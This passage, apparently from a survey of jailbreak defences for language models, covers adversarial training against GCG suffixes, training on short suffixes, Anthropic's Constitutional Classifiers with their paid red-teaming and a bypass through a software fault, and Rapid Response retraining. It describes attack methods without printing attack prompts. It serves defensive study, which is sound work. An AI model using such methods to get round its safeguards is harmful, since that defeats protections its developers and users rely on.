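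The last test used a single training run per model because attacks at the start of a text take far more computation. It shows that the learned protection can be narrow, since the attacker still used GCG and changed only the string's position.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a model of fixed size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. The defender did even worse when the attack or its position was new, but did better with larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

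### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

An attacker can also use a longer string, in which case its length acts as the budget. Longer strings are generally more effective but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a defender can train on much shorter suffixes (strings at the end of a request) than the attacker will use. They conclude that training on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M.

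Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, with a single attention layer and no non-linear functions. Its prompt contains N worked examples, followed by a new x whose label the model has to predict. Each example pairs a list of d numbers, x, with a label y = w·x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples. The attacker appends M further examples and can change the x in each by up to ε in ℓ2 norm.

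If training uses M_train appended examples and the attack uses M_test, the expected squared error under attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N²·M_test² / M_train⁴)

The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the defender can keep this term constant by doubling the suffix length used in training.

The proof assumes that:

- neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt;
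- ε grows in proportion to √d;
- training starts from particular small weights and continues indefinitely;
- training minimises a formula that is never below the true worst-case loss, because the exact loss is too hard to analyse.

The bound is too loose to show that the trained model is useful. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero is unaffected by any suffix, and its expected error is ½Tr(Λ), where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Tr(Λ) is the sum of their variances. The full bound includes the term 2Tr(Λ), so it is always more than four times that error. The theorem shows how this upper bound on the error scales with the two lengths, but the case for short training depends mainly on the experiments.

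Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 for every model. This fits the square-root rule but does not distinguish it from other formulas that rise with the attack suffix length and fall with the training suffix length, many of which would probably correlate with success too.

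Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against attacks with 120 tokens. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Training on longer suffixes did not reliably help against other types of attack. Before training, PAIR, which adds no suffix, succeeded against the model Vicuna 84% of the time. Afterwards it succeeded between 42% and 55% of the time, with no steady improvement as the training suffixes grew. The success rate of DeepInception, which also adds no suffix, fell from 76% to zero once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. Training on short suffixes can therefore prepare a model for attacks with longer ones, but how well it prepares the model for another type of attack depends on the attack.

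### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

Developers can also screen a language model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the AI company Anthropic. One classifier reads the user's input. A second reads the answer as the model writes it, updates its estimate of harm after every token, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

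The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, or combine them with known jailbreaks. A language model also invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.

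The output classifier checks the answer for harmful information. A jailbreak can take any form, but it fails if the answer lacks that information, much as a malicious PDF fails without its conserved features. The attacker can still ask for a coded or obscured answer, so Sharma and colleagues also train the input classifier to block such requests.

The researchers tested an early version of the classifiers against new attacks by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000, and the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software,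 which continued to release text after the classifier had flagged it.

This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later version raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, but these results come from automated tests. The strongest evidence of robustness therefore comes from the early version rather than the practical one.

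The participants did extract some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues accept this because they aim to stop universal jailbreaks. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to do serious harm. If a single answer were enough, the result would be less reassuring.

### Retraining after the first few attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) expect some attacks to succeed, so in *Rapid Response* they propose watching for new jailbreaks and updating the defence after seeing a few, as the continual training methods do for image networks. Each time the defender observes a jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender trains the defence on them.

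Their benchmark covers six attack strategies, including rewritten requests and multi-turn conversations. For each strategy, the defender sees one or a few successful examples and then faces two tests. The first uses new attacks that follow the same strategy unchanged, and the second uses an unseen variant, such as an attacker might try after the original method stops working.

The best of five methods fine-tuned a classifier that screens the model's input. With one observed example per strategy and about 1,000 generated ones, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on the modified ones, averaged over three language models. An attack that had succeeded half the time would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if it was a modified one. Another method, which generated text patterns to filter out jailbreaks, was also very effective against the same attacks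 but lost much more of its effect against modified ones. Generating more examples improved the classifier far more than using a more capable model to write them.

The classifier's refusal rate on harmless requests barely rose. Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because its training data included harmless requests from the same collection as the test. The modified attacks were variants of strategies the defender had already seen, so the results do not show how the classifier would perform against a seventh strategy that the defender had not seen.

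The method, like Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for learning from real attacks, assumes that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. An attack keeps working until the defender notices it and finishes retraining. This delay matters less when the attacker needs many answers over a long period than when one conversation is enough.
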